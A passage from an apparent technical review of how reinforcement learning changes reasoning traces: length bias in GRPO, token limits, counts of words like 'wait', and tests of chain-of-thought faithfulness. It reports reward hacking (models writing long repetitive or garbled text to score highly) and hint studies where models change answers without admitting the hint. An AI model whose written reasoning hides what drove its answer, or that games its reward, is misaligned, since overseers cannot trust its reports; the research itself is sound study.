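Liu and colleagues remove two divisions from the formula and call the result Dr. GRPO. Where the software needs a denominator, they use a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens a response may have. In the coat example, each wrong response is 0.5 below the average reward. With a constant of 1,000, every token in both responses gets a penalty of 0.0005, as in the last column of the table. The long wrong answer now gets ten times the total penalty of the short one because it has ten times as many tokens.

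They also remove the division by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If one response in a group of 16 is correct, its advantage under GRPO is about 3.9. If eight are correct, each has an advantage of 1. Without the division, the advantages would be 0.94 and 0.5, which are much closer together.

In the main test, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on competition mathematics with each formula. Response length and reward rose together under both, so the bias cannot explain all of the growth in length. But under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the gains in reward had slowed, which did not happen under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics tests, the model trained with Dr. GRPO also gave much shorter wrong answers without losing accuracy. The extra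 text that GRPO encouraged evidently did little to help the model solve problems.

In a second test, Liu and colleagues gave a small Llama model from Meta extra pretraining on mathematics, then trained it with GRPO. Accuracy and length rose together, as in DeepSeek's curve, and a reader could have concluded that the model had learned to reason at length. But the corrected formula curbed the growth in length, which suggests that the bias had caused part of it.

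These experiments used small models and math questions, so the bias could be larger or smaller in a model the size of R1-Zero. They still show that a rise in average length is weak evidence until someone has checked how the training software treats length.

### An opposite result from a larger model

A much larger experiment found the reverse. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a trillion-parameter model that Ant Group and several Chinese universities trained from a pretrained model without human-written reasoning. They tested their design choices, including whether to divide by response length, on a smaller version with 104 billion parameters.

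| | Liu and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 1.5 billion parameters | 104 billion parameters |
| With division by length | Responses keep growing after the gains in reward slow | Responses stay about the same length |
| Without division by length | Growth is more limited, and wrong answers are much shorter | Responses grow |

Both results can be right. Tang and colleagues explain theirs by noting that, without the division, a correct 1,000-token response has ten times the total influence on the model of a correct 100-token response. A pretrained model tends to write short responses, so if its occasional long ones are right more often, this extra influence teaches it to write more. With the division, each token of the 1,000-token response gets a tenth of the boost that each token of the 100-token response gets, and the model may never learn to reason at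 length.

Liu and colleagues argue that dividing by length punishes long wrong responses too lightly. But the division weakens what the model learns from every long response, right or wrong, so its effect on length should depend on whether the long responses in a particular run are mostly correct. Researchers could test this by varying the difficulty of the questions. The two experiments also differ in other ways. For example, Tang and colleagues raised the token limit in stages, and Liu and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation along with the division by length.

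The algorithm's name therefore doesn't reliably indicate how it affects length. Liu and colleagues write that GRPO favours long responses because of the division. Tang and colleagues also write that it favours long responses, but they mean a version without that division. Anyone interpreting a length curve needs to know what the software computed.

Tang and colleagues also trained the same 104-billion-parameter model with four algorithms, using the same data and learning rate. The two algorithms that put more weight on unlikely tokens lengthened responses faster than GRPO did, and one that divides by length produced little growth. The two models whose responses grew fastest also improved fastest, although their training was less stable. The algorithm can thus change how quickly responses grow, but some of that growth seems to accompany real learning.

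### Length inertia

Responses can get longer during training even when the problems don't require it. Tang and colleagues tracked simple questions that a model got right at its first attempt, and found that its responses to them kept growing as training continued, with no accuracy left to gain. They call this "length inertia" and attribute it to the undivided formula, which gives longer responses more credit.

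They also compared limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens per response. With the higher limit, the average response was nearly twice as long, but the reward was only slightly higher. They conclude that the model used the extra space on every kind of question, not just hard ones.

The comparison of limits is the stronger evidence because it changes one setting and measures both outcomes. The finding about easy questions depends on how the researchers chose them. If they chose new ones from each batch, a better model would have got harder questions right at the first attempt, and the average length could have grown for that reason alone. Using the same questions throughout training would avoid this problem.

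DeepSeek-R1 seems to behave differently. It uses fewer than 7,000 reasoning tokens on simple competition problems, more than 18,000 on the hardest, and fewer than 100 on a question like 1 + 1. But reinforcement learning may not explain the last figure. DeepSeek's supervised fine-tuning data included short worked answers to simple sums, created to keep such responses concise, so R1 could have learned to be brief by imitation. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 still reasons too much about some simple questions.

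### Longer without improvement, better without growth

Responses often get longer as models improve during training. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on a range of openly available models, reports that a model with 7 billion parameters more than tripled its performance in 80 training steps, while its responses grew from about 300 tokens to over 1,200. The study warns that growth in length "may be unhealthy", because longer responses do not always contain more reasoning. After checking for this, it concludes that the growth was meaningful in most of its models.

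Tang and colleagues found a clear case of unhealthy growth in a training run whose format reward required tags only around the reasoning. Responses grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat. When the researchers read the responses, they found that the model was writing endless garbled text after its answer. The growth stopped once they also required tags around the answer and gave no credit unless the response ended immediately after them. The length curve alone would have looked much like R1-Zero's, even though the extra text came after the reasoning trace.

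The same project also made its model more accurate while shortening its traces. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, the researchers collected several of the model's responses to each question, kept the shortest correct trace, and had the model remove passages it judged redundant. They fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the results. Accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 84.2% to 88.1% with much shorter traces, so the earlier model had not needed all the text that reinforcement learning had taught it to write.

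In the last stage of training, Tang and colleagues taught the model to work at three levels of effort, which the user chooses with an instruction.

| Effort | Average tokens per response | AIME 2026 | Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% |

Going from low to medium effort used about 3.4 times as many tokens and raised both scores by about 22 points. Going from medium to high multiplied the tokens by another 2.6 but added only 0.6 points on AIME and 4.3 on the harder tournament. Extra length helps up to a point, and that point comes later for harder problems.

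*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern across many versions of three small models, trained with different ways of controlling length. In many cases accuracy rose with length, reached a peak, and then levelled off or fell. If a later checkpoint writes longer responses than an earlier one, only the accuracy scores can show whether it is still approaching the peak or has already passed it.

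### The token limit

Every training run sets a maximum response length, and this limit affects the length curve even when most responses never reach it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, describes one project that allowed 24,000 tokens, where responses settled at about 9,000, and another that allowed 16,000, where they settled at about 5,000. Models don't always use all the available space, but the responses that do hit the limit tend to be for the hardest questions. A low limit therefore cuts short the traces that researchers studying long reasoning care about.

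*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) shows how unevenly a token limit can affect different problems. It considers a limit of 8,192 tokens for a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. More than 75% of the model's responses to AIME problems were longer than that, compared with 15% for MATH500, a set of easier competition problems. Training with this limit still improved token efficiency by 71%. Researchers studying the same model could reach quite different views of how much the limit mattered, depending on which of the two sets they used.

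Developers often raise the limit in stages, which causes jumps in the length curve that have little to do with the model. Tang and colleagues started at 4,000 tokens and doubled the limit every 800 training steps until it reached 64,000. Another project in the survey raised it from 8,000 to 16,000 and then to 24,000. Its model improved each time, but it was also getting more training, so we can't credit the improvement to the limit alone. Raising the limit gradually can also restrain length. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports that going gradually from 2,048 tokens to 24,576 prevented excessive growth and made training faster.

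The cleanest way to measure the effect of a token limit is to repeat the training with only the limit changed, as Tang and colleagues did with 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Outside researchers could try this on the open models that Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3*, because the Allen Institute for AI published the data, training code and checkpoints from every stage. One of these models, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, has 7 billion parameters and, like R1-Zero, was trained without supervised fine-tuning. Researchers could retrain it under two limits to see how much of any change in length or accuracy came from the higher limit.

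### Penalties on length

Since long responses cost money, developers also train models to be brief. One method in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* subtracts a penalty from the reward:

```
reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − β × length × max(share of the group that is correct, 1/G)
```

β sets how heavily length counts, and G is again the number of responses to the question. The penalty is largest on questions the model usually solves, where long reasoning is least likely to be needed, and smallest on questions it almost never solves.

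Suppose β is 0.0001 and the group has 16 responses. On a question that all 16 get right, an extra 1,000 tokens lower the reward by 0.1, so they are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. On a question that all 16 get wrong, the same tokens lower the reward by about 0.006. If β were ten times larger, 1,000 tokens on the easy question would cancel the reward for a correct answer. The model would then maximize its reward by writing very little, even if it got some answers wrong as a result.

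A training formula can also penalize long responses through a term that has another purpose. Many algorithms include a term that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, PPO applies this term to every token and adds up the results, so longer responses tend to receive a larger penalty. GRPO includes the term in a different way. The paper suggests that PPO's version may stop responses from growing, which would make a model trained with PPO look as if it had learned to reason less.

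When traces become shorter after training of this kind, a researcher should therefore check the reward before concluding that the model has become more efficient. The model may have learned to skip unnecessary steps or just to stop writing sooner, and its accuracy on hard questions will usually show which.

### Comparing two checkpoints fairly

The simplest way to study this change is to ask two checkpoints the same questions and compare the length of their responses. A training curve is a poor substitute because the questions can change from step to step. Tang and colleagues, for instance, switched to harder training data partway through the first stage. The questions should be ones that neither checkpoint has trained on, and they should cover a range of difficulty because length varies so much between easy and hard problems.

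Prompt wording matters most for the earliest checkpoints, which do not reliably answer questions. Liu and colleagues found that one 7-billion-parameter model fresh from pretraining averaged 0% on five mathematics tests with DeepSeek's prompt and 38.2% with the question alone. Researchers who used only DeepSeek's prompt to compare checkpoints would credit reinforcement learning with abilities the model already had. They can instead test the early checkpoint with several prompts and report both the best result and the result for the prompt used on every checkpoint.

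Sampling settings also affect length. A model can always choose the most likely next token, or it can choose at random among likely ones, with a setting called temperature controlling how much the choices vary. DeepSeek found that always choosing the most likely token made long responses more repetitive and results more variable between checkpoints, so it tested its models at a temperature of 0.6. R1-Zero generated its training responses at a temperature of 1, so their length isn't directly comparable to length on a test. A fair comparison between checkpoints uses the same settings for both and several answers to each question.

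They also need the same token limit, and the researcher should report how many responses hit it. *GlyphBench* (2026), for example, trained a model with reinforcement learning and tested it on other reasoning problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens. Average output fell from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700 while accuracy rose, but the share of responses that hit the limit also fell, from 22.55% to 6.54%. If those responses each counted as 32,000 tokens, the ones that finished averaged about 6,000 tokens both before and after training. The model seems to have learned to finish more often, without writing much less when it did. *SimpleRL-Zoo* tracks both the share of responses that the limit cuts off and the average length of those that end on their own during training.

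The researcher should measure the length of the trace and the final answer separately. Otherwise, garbled text after the answer, as in Tang and colleagues' early run, or a longer explanation for the user would look like extra reasoning. Some training methods control the two parts separately. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* sets limits of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens for the answer, separate from its limits on overall length. If an early checkpoint doesn't use the tags that mark the end of the reasoning, the researcher needs another rule for finding where the answer begins, and should apply it to both checkpoints.

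Correct and incorrect responses also need separate averages, because a change in accuracy can hide a change in length. In this invented example, both kinds of response get longer, but the overall average falls:

| Checkpoint | Correct answers | Average length when correct | Average length when wrong | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 2,000 tokens | 6,000 tokens | 4,400 tokens |
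| Later | 80% | 3,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |

The later checkpoint gets more questions right, and correct responses are shorter than wrong ones. Averaging the lengths of correct and wrong responses separately would also reveal the pattern Liu and colleagues predict, in which mainly the wrong answers get longer.

Even the average trace length for correct answers can mislead, since a better model solves harder questions, which need longer traces. One fix is to compare length only on questions that both checkpoints answer correctly. Tang and colleagues compared their finished model with four others in this way. On the AIME problems that all five solved, theirs used 6,368 tokens on average, less than half as many as any of the others. This method leaves out the hardest problems, so it supports claims about efficiency better than claims about how a model handles difficulty.

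How the researcher measures accuracy also matters. Tang and colleagues tracked how often a single response was correct, and how often at least one of 1,024 responses was. Single-response accuracy kept rising throughout training, while the 1,024-response measure rose early and then stopped. They interpret this as an early period in which the model discovers new ways to solve problems, followed by a longer one in which it learns to use them reliably. If responses are still getting longer in the later period, the extra text may be making the model more consistent without enabling it to solve new kinds of problems.

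Finally, researchers should train more than one model from the same starting point. Testing a checkpoint 64 times, as DeepSeek did on AIME, reduces the noise in measuring that checkpoint, but it doesn't show whether a second training run would give the same result. The error bars in *GlyphBench* have a similar limitation because they only show how much the results depend on the choice of problems. Tang and colleagues offer some reassurance, since their three runs with different learning rates ended with similar lengths and rewards. But if responses grow by 2,000 tokens between two checkpoints, and repeated runs differ by 1,500 tokens at the same step, much of the growth could be chance.

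## What do changes in the wording of reasoning show about training?

Training often makes a model write phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" more often. This change is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because a model can learn to sound careful without getting better at finding its mistakes. The model may also have been able to write these phrases before the training that seems to have produced them.

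### Counting words

The quickest way to measure style is to count a few chosen words in the traces of each checkpoint, but researchers choose different words. *SRPO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for three groups of phrases: rechecking ("recheck", "double check"), hesitation ("wait", "but", "maybe", "aha") and exploration ("another way", "hold on"). *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counted only "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate". *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) concentrated on "wait", which it found to be the most common sign of reflection in DeepSeek's R1 models.

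The coat trace contains the sentence "Wait, let me check the subtraction", which counts as reflection on the SRPO list but not on Wang and colleagues' list. The SRPO list would also count "The coat costs £80, but the shop takes off 25%" as reflection, although the model isn't checking anything there.

The unit that researchers count matters as much as their list of phrases. SRPO counts the responses that contain at least one of its phrases, and a longer response has more chances to contain one. If a model writes "wait" about once in every 1,000 tokens, at random places, the word will appear in about 39% of its 500-token responses and about 95% of its 3,000-token responses. If training lengthened the responses from 500 to 3,000 tokens and changed nothing else, the share of "reflective" responses would more than double.

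Dividing word counts by the number of tokens avoids this, and *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* does so for seven words, including "alternatively" and "however". But a rate can also mislead, because it falls when a model makes the same two checks in a longer response. Reporting both the count and the rate is safer.

In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) reduced false positives by combining a keyword list with a language model, GPT-4o-mini, that judged whether each response contained reflection. This helps with stray uses of "but", though it still doesn't show whether the reflection found anything.

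### Labelling what each passage does

Researchers can instead label passages by their function. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) divides R1's traces into a few large stages. The model defines the problem, then works through it once to a provisional answer in the "blooming cycle". In one or more "reconstruction cycles", it goes back over its work or tries another approach, and then it settles on a final answer. The coat trace is a small example, with the arithmetic as far as £52 as the blooming cycle and the passage from "Wait" onwards as a reconstruction cycle.

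Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, wanted smaller units and a scheme based on a tested theory, so they borrowed one from Alan Schoenfeld. He had studied hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud as they worked on unfamiliar mathematics problems. He found that students often had the knowledge they needed but failed because they managed it badly. Many started trying things as soon as they had read the question, without analysing it or making a plan.

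His scheme had six kinds of episode, and Li and colleagues added a seventh, Monitor. The examples here are sentences a model might write about the coat.

| Label | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Repeats the question | "The coat starts at £80." |
| Analyse | Recalls a rule or works out a relationship | "The further discount applies to the reduced price." |
| Plan | Announces the next step | "Now the extra 10%." |
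| Implement | Carries out a step | "10% of 80 is 8, so take off another £8." |
| Explore | Tries out an idea or a guess | "Maybe the two discounts add up to 35%." |
| Verify | Judges whether something is correct | "Yes, that works." |
| Monitor | Hesitates or moves between episodes | "Hmm, wait." |

The original coat trace has no Analyse sentence. It goes straight from planning the second discount to calculating it, much like Schoenfeld's students. A word count would not show this, and would score the trace higher for its "wait".

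Single sentences are sometimes hard to classify because a model can make a plan in the middle of a check. Li and colleagues therefore also gave each paragraph one of three broader labels: General for the main attempt, Explore for a detour, and Verify for a check. They labelled 38 of R1's responses to questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, for a total of 915 paragraphs and 3,087 sentences. Two of the researchers tried the labelling instructions on five responses each and revised them, and three trained annotators then labelled the rest.

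They also tested whether GPT-4.1 could take over the labelling. Given the instructions and some examples, it matched the human label on 80.5% of the sentences in a test set. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.764. This is good agreement between a model and people, but it doesn't show how well people agree with each other. The agreement also seems to depend on the traces, because GPT-4.1 matched only 68.1% of the human labels when the researchers used all the sentences.

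GPT-4.1 gave the Verify label to about 28% of the test sentences, compared with about 20% for people, mostly because it mislabeled analysis and calculation as checking. In a study of reflection that used GPT-4.1's labels, a checkpoint that only wrote more analysis would therefore seem to check its work more.

Li and colleagues labelled traces from one finished model, so their results can't show what training changed. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* comes closer because it tracks the share of each behaviour during training, though its list of behaviours is shorter. GPT-4.1-mini marked where a model backtracked, verified a result, set a subgoal or went through possibilities one by one.

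### The claim that reinforcement learning creates reflection

The best-known evidence for this claim is a single trace from an intermediate version of DeepSeek's R1-Zero. While solving an equation with nested square roots, the model stopped partway through, wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and went back over its steps. DeepSeek presented this "aha moment" as an example of the model learning to rethink its approach without anyone teaching it to, and many later papers adopted the phrase.

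One trace cannot show how often the model did this or whether it could have done so before. SRPO is more systematic. Its researchers, at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, used reinforcement learning to train a pretrained 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, first on mathematics problems and then on programming problems as well. They called a response that contained any of their phrases an "aha response". They found few signs of checking early in training and a gradual increase as it continued. In some responses to mathematics problems, the model wrote a computer program, unprompted, to check its result.

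The training prompt did not mention reflection, and the reward depended on the correct answer and the right format, with a small penalty for mixing languages. The word "wait" was not rewarded directly, so the model presumably wrote it more often because responses that contained it earned more reward.

The Kuaishou researchers also varied the training problems. A model trained only on mathematics wrote longer responses, checked its steps, and carried this habit over to programming tasks. A model trained only on programming mostly wrote code straight away, with little reasoning. Evidently, reinforcement learning produces reflection only when the training problems reward it.

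The researchers go further and conclude that the model developed a "self-verification" ability, but their counts can't support this. A response could be counted just for containing "but" or "maybe", and responses grew longer during the mathematics stage, which would raise the count anyway. The count also doesn't distinguish a check that catches an error from one that overlooks it, as in the coat trace.

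### Reflection in models without reinforcement learning

Reflection can appear before reinforcement learning, which suggests that this training doesn't create it. Zhu and colleagues found that a pretrained Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters reflected in about 0.6% of cases on MATH500. Its wording differed slightly from a reasoning model's. In one response, it numbered its steps and began the eighth with "Reconsider".

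The researchers then took traces by a reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned from the pretrained Qwen model, cut each one just before the word "wait", and had the pretrained model continue. The pretrained model now reflected in 18.6% of cases, compared with almost 100% for the fine-tuned model.

This is good evidence that the ability to write reflection comes from pretraining. It is weaker evidence that pretrained models can check their work, because they continue text in the style they find, and the inserted traces were in the style of a model that often writes "wait". The comparison also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning itself, because the fine-tuned model had learned by imitating R1's output.

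Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for mathematics repeatedly on a single problem, and compared checkpoints from the training. Training on one geometry problem raised the model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems raised it to 35.9%.

The pretrained model already used "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate" in some of its responses. With training on one problem, the number of test responses containing these words increased, especially after about 1,250 steps. With training on 1,209 problems, it fell slightly. Both kinds of training produced similar accuracy, so the change in how often these words appeared probably does not explain the improvement.

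The increase may be a side effect of a term in the training formula that encourages variety. At about the same time, the model's responses to its one training problem became much longer and more varied, and eventually turned into multilingual gibberish around a correct calculation. The test responses stayed readable, but they may have become longer and more varied for the same reason.

Imitation can also produce reflection. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned nine instruction-tuned models on R1's traces for mathematics problems. Before this training, fewer than 5% of the Qwen models' responses to MATH500 contained reflection. After only 8,000 examples, about 75% did. In the two models that the researchers examined most closely, reflective responses were about 2,000 tokens longer than the others.

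Accuracy fell at the same time, from 50% to 45% in the largest model, which had 14 billion parameters, and to about a quarter of its original value in Google's Gemma 3 1B. The largest model passed its original score after 16,000 examples, but the smallest Qwen model had not recovered after 220,000.

To find out why, the researchers gave the models chains of simple sums with 5 to 15 operations. After training on 8,000 examples, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy had dropped by 30%, and its average response had grown from about 600 tokens to 3,600. At this point, the models often repeated "wait" and restated the same equation several times, but still made the same kinds of arithmetic mistake. A model trained on 64,000 examples checked its steps more effectively. Luo and colleagues conclude that small models first copy the surface features of long reasoning, and that the extra text gives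 them more chances to make mistakes.

When a model goes through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, its reflective words may come from the examples it imitated. Imitating those examples can't explain the reflective words of R1-Zero or the SRPO model, which both skipped supervised fine-tuning. In those cases, reinforcement learning probably made a rare habit common. Whether reinforcement learning did more than this depends on what the reflection achieves.

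### How often reflection changes the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, with between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model then marked every line that gave a possible final answer. People checked 426 of these marks and judged 94% correct.

The researchers treated everything after the first candidate answer as reflection and compared each candidate with the one before it. By this definition, the coat trace contains one reflection. After reaching 52, the model checks the subtraction and reaches 52 again.

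More than 90% of the reflection in the real traces repeated the previous answer, whether right or wrong, and for most models less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Depending on the model, reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where it would seem more valuable.

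The 90% figure makes reflection look worse than it is, because a check on a right answer can only confirm it. A fairer test is how often a wrong answer leads to a right one. In two small models that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned, the next candidate answer after a wrong one was correct only about 4% to 6% of the time.

They also used a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first candidate answer, which cut off the reflection that followed. The model used 29.9% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so wrong answers rose by about a quarter, from 15.3% to 19.1%. When a second model predicted which questions needed more reflection and allowed up to three candidates on those, Qwen3-8B used 24.5% fewer tokens and its accuracy was 81.8%. Reflection therefore improved accuracy somewhat, but it used many tokens.

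The definition also leaves out any checking before the first answer, though some of the most useful checking may happen then. If the model had noticed halfway through the coat problem that the further 10% applies to £60, and then reached £54, Kang and colleagues would have counted a correct first answer and no reflection.

### Why reflective traces make good training material

Models improve by learning from traces full of reflection, which is odd if reflection seldom changes the answer. Kang and colleagues investigated this with traces by R1 and Qwen3-8B that repeated the correct answer more than six times. They made six versions of the training data, cutting every trace at its first candidate answer in one version, at its second in the next, and so on up to the sixth. The original model then finished each response. Each version had 28 million tokens, so the one with the least reflection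 covered 6,754 questions and the one with the most covered 3,405.

The two models trained on these data, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion, did better with more reflection, even though they saw half as many questions. The researchers then split the gain into how much more often the first candidate was right and how much the later reflection added. They did the same for two models before and after reinforcement learning.

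| Training compared | Gain from better first answers | Gain from reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on traces cut at the sixth answer instead of the first | 3.75 points | 0.3 points |
| Reinforcement learning, 7-billion-parameter model | 7.7 points | 0.1 points |
| Reinforcement learning, 32-billion-parameter model | 4.6 points | 0.3 points |

Nearly all of the improvement came before the model began to reflect. The models trained on the most reflective traces wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per response than those trained on the least, but gained almost nothing from them. Kang and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that reflective traces show a model several ways to solve the same problem, which helps it choose a better one at the start.

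Researchers tested whether models can learn to correct themselves from examples. For about 6,000 problems, they had one trace in which Qwen3-8B corrected a wrong answer and one in which it only confirmed a right answer. They mixed the two kinds in five proportions, from no corrections to all corrections, and fine-tuned models on each mixture. The models' accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points across the five mixtures, and the models became no better at replacing a wrong answer with a right one.

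In these two pairs of checkpoints, "wait" became more common and scores rose after reinforcement learning, but it would be almost entirely wrong to conclude that the models had learned to catch their mistakes. These were open models from 2025, tested on mathematics problems, and newer or larger models may benefit more from reflection.

### Training that removes backtracking

If reflection were essential, a model that lost most of it should get worse. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* partly tests this. It took a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output and gave it extra reward for correct answers within a target length, which was longer for harder questions. On AIME problems, backtracking fell from over 30% of the labelled behaviours to just above 10%. The shares of verification, subgoal setting and enumeration hardly changed, so other behaviours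 must have taken up most of the difference.

Average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, while the average response shrank from 10,177 tokens to 3,092. Much of the backtracking was evidently unnecessary. The original model reflected repeatedly even when asked for 1 + 1, while a model trained with a closely related method answered directly.

But the training also rewarded correct answers, so the model may have improved at mathematics in ways that made up for losing some useful backtracking. The researchers labelled behaviours only for this small model. When a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a similar bonus, its score fell slightly, from 80.95% to 79.83%, and its responses became about 38% shorter.

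Word counts alone don't show whether training improved accuracy. In another run in the same study, the researchers cut off responses at 8,192 tokens during training. Reflective words became rarer in that run too, but average accuracy fell to 55.3%, whereas it had risen under the other method.

Zhu and colleagues found signs that reflection can help. They identified a pattern in the models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) that separates moments just before "wait" from similar moments without it. Strengthening this pattern made the models reflect more and improved their results by up to 12%. Weakening it shortened the output by more than 32% without a significant loss of accuracy. Both results would make sense if a little reflection helps and most of the rest is repetition, which would also fit the results of Kang and colleagues.

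### When two curves rise together

Papers on training often show reflection and accuracy rising together. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) developed a reward model, a separate model that scores each step of a solution, and used its scores for reinforcement learning instead of checking the final answer. As training continued, phrases such as "rethink" and "let's check" became more common per 1,000 tokens, and accuracy on MATH500 rose. With two older reward models, the phrases hardly increased and accuracy collapsed. The researchers write that the "temporal co-movement" of phrase frequency and accuracy suggests that their method "fosters more meaningful reasoning behaviors".

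The trouble is that training changes many things at once. A model may learn to choose better methods, make fewer arithmetic slips and put its answer in the right format while it also picks up a habit of writing "let's check". All of these curves would rise together, and any of the first three could explain the higher scores. In this invented example, reflection and accuracy rise in step, although reflection makes no difference at all:

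| Checkpoint | Responses with reflection | Correct, with reflection | Correct, without reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Middle | 40% | 55% | 55% |
| Late | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A graph of the second column against overall accuracy would be a perfect straight line. Only the last two columns show that, at any given checkpoint, a response with reflection is no more likely to be correct than one without it.

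The comparison with the older reward models is stronger evidence than a single pair of curves because it shows what happened when reflection did not increase. But according to Zhang and colleagues, those runs failed because the models found that they could earn high scores by writing very long, repetitive text. The repetition accounts for the collapse in accuracy, and it may also have kept the rate of reflective phrases down.

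A better analysis would separate responses with and without reflection at each checkpoint. It would also compare several attempts at the same question, because a question's difficulty could affect both the amount of reflection and the chance of a right answer. Even then, an attempt may contain more reflection because it has already gone wrong, which would make reflection look harmful.

The only way around this is to deliberately change the amount of reflection and measure the effect on accuracy. Kang and colleagues did this by stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer, and by training models on traces with different amounts of reflection but the same number of tokens. Researchers could run the early-stopping test on every checkpoint of a model. If reinforcement learning had taught the model to correct itself, stopping it early would reduce accuracy more at later checkpoints than at earlier ones.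 Changing a single step in one trace instead tests whether that step influenced the answer.

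## Does the written reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

The written reasoning usually shows only part of how the model reached its answer. Researchers have good evidence that the words in a trace can change the answer, but much weaker evidence that models compute their answers in the way their traces describe. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what determined the answer, which is different from whether the reasoning is correct. If the model that priced the coat at £52 really did take 10% of £80, its trace is faithful even though it describes a mistake.

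### Four claims about a trace

Statements about reasoning traces range from descriptions of the text to claims about what happens inside the model, and each kind needs different evidence.

| Claim | Example from the coat trace | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Feature: the text has a certain property | The trace contains a check | A clear definition that readers or software apply consistently |
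| Prediction: the property goes with success or failure | Traces that take 10% of £80 usually end in a wrong price | Success rates with and without the property, on questions of similar difficulty |
| Influence: the text changed the answer | Writing "another £8" led the model to £52 | Repeated runs in which only that text differs |
| Mechanism: the model computed the answer as described | The model worked out 10% of 80 and subtracted it from 60 | Measurements inside the model, and changes to its activations that alter the answer as the description predicts |

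Each claim is stronger than the one above it. A mechanistic claim is about the computation inside the model, not the text it writes.

Showing that a written step influenced the answer doesn't show how the model produced that step. Suppose a researcher changes "another £8" to "another £6" and the model then answers £54. The written amount evidently influenced the answer. But the trace would look the same whether the model produced the original £8 by calculating it, by recalling that 10% of 80 is 8, or by following the pattern of similar problems in its training data.

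### Planting a hint

One common test of faithfulness gives the model a reason for its answer that the researcher already knows about:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

In the coat example, the hint might be that a professor believes the price is £50. If the model changes its answer from £54 to £50 but its trace contains only arithmetic, the trace omits the reason for the change.

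*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues gave models example multiple-choice questions where the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

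*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 exam and graduate-level science questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Five kinds of hint added text, which mentioned a Stanford professor's opinion, the model's supposed earlier answer, an answer key in the question's metadata, what an automated grader expected, or an answer key that someone had obtained without permission. The sixth kind only moved the wrong answer to option A. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of 35,856 attempts, or about 29%.

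Young then used two methods to measure how often the traces acknowledged the hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Separately, a program looked for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Model | Acknowledged the hint, according to Claude | Acknowledged the hint, according to the program and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
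| gpt-oss-120b | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| All 12 models | 69.7% | 82.6% |

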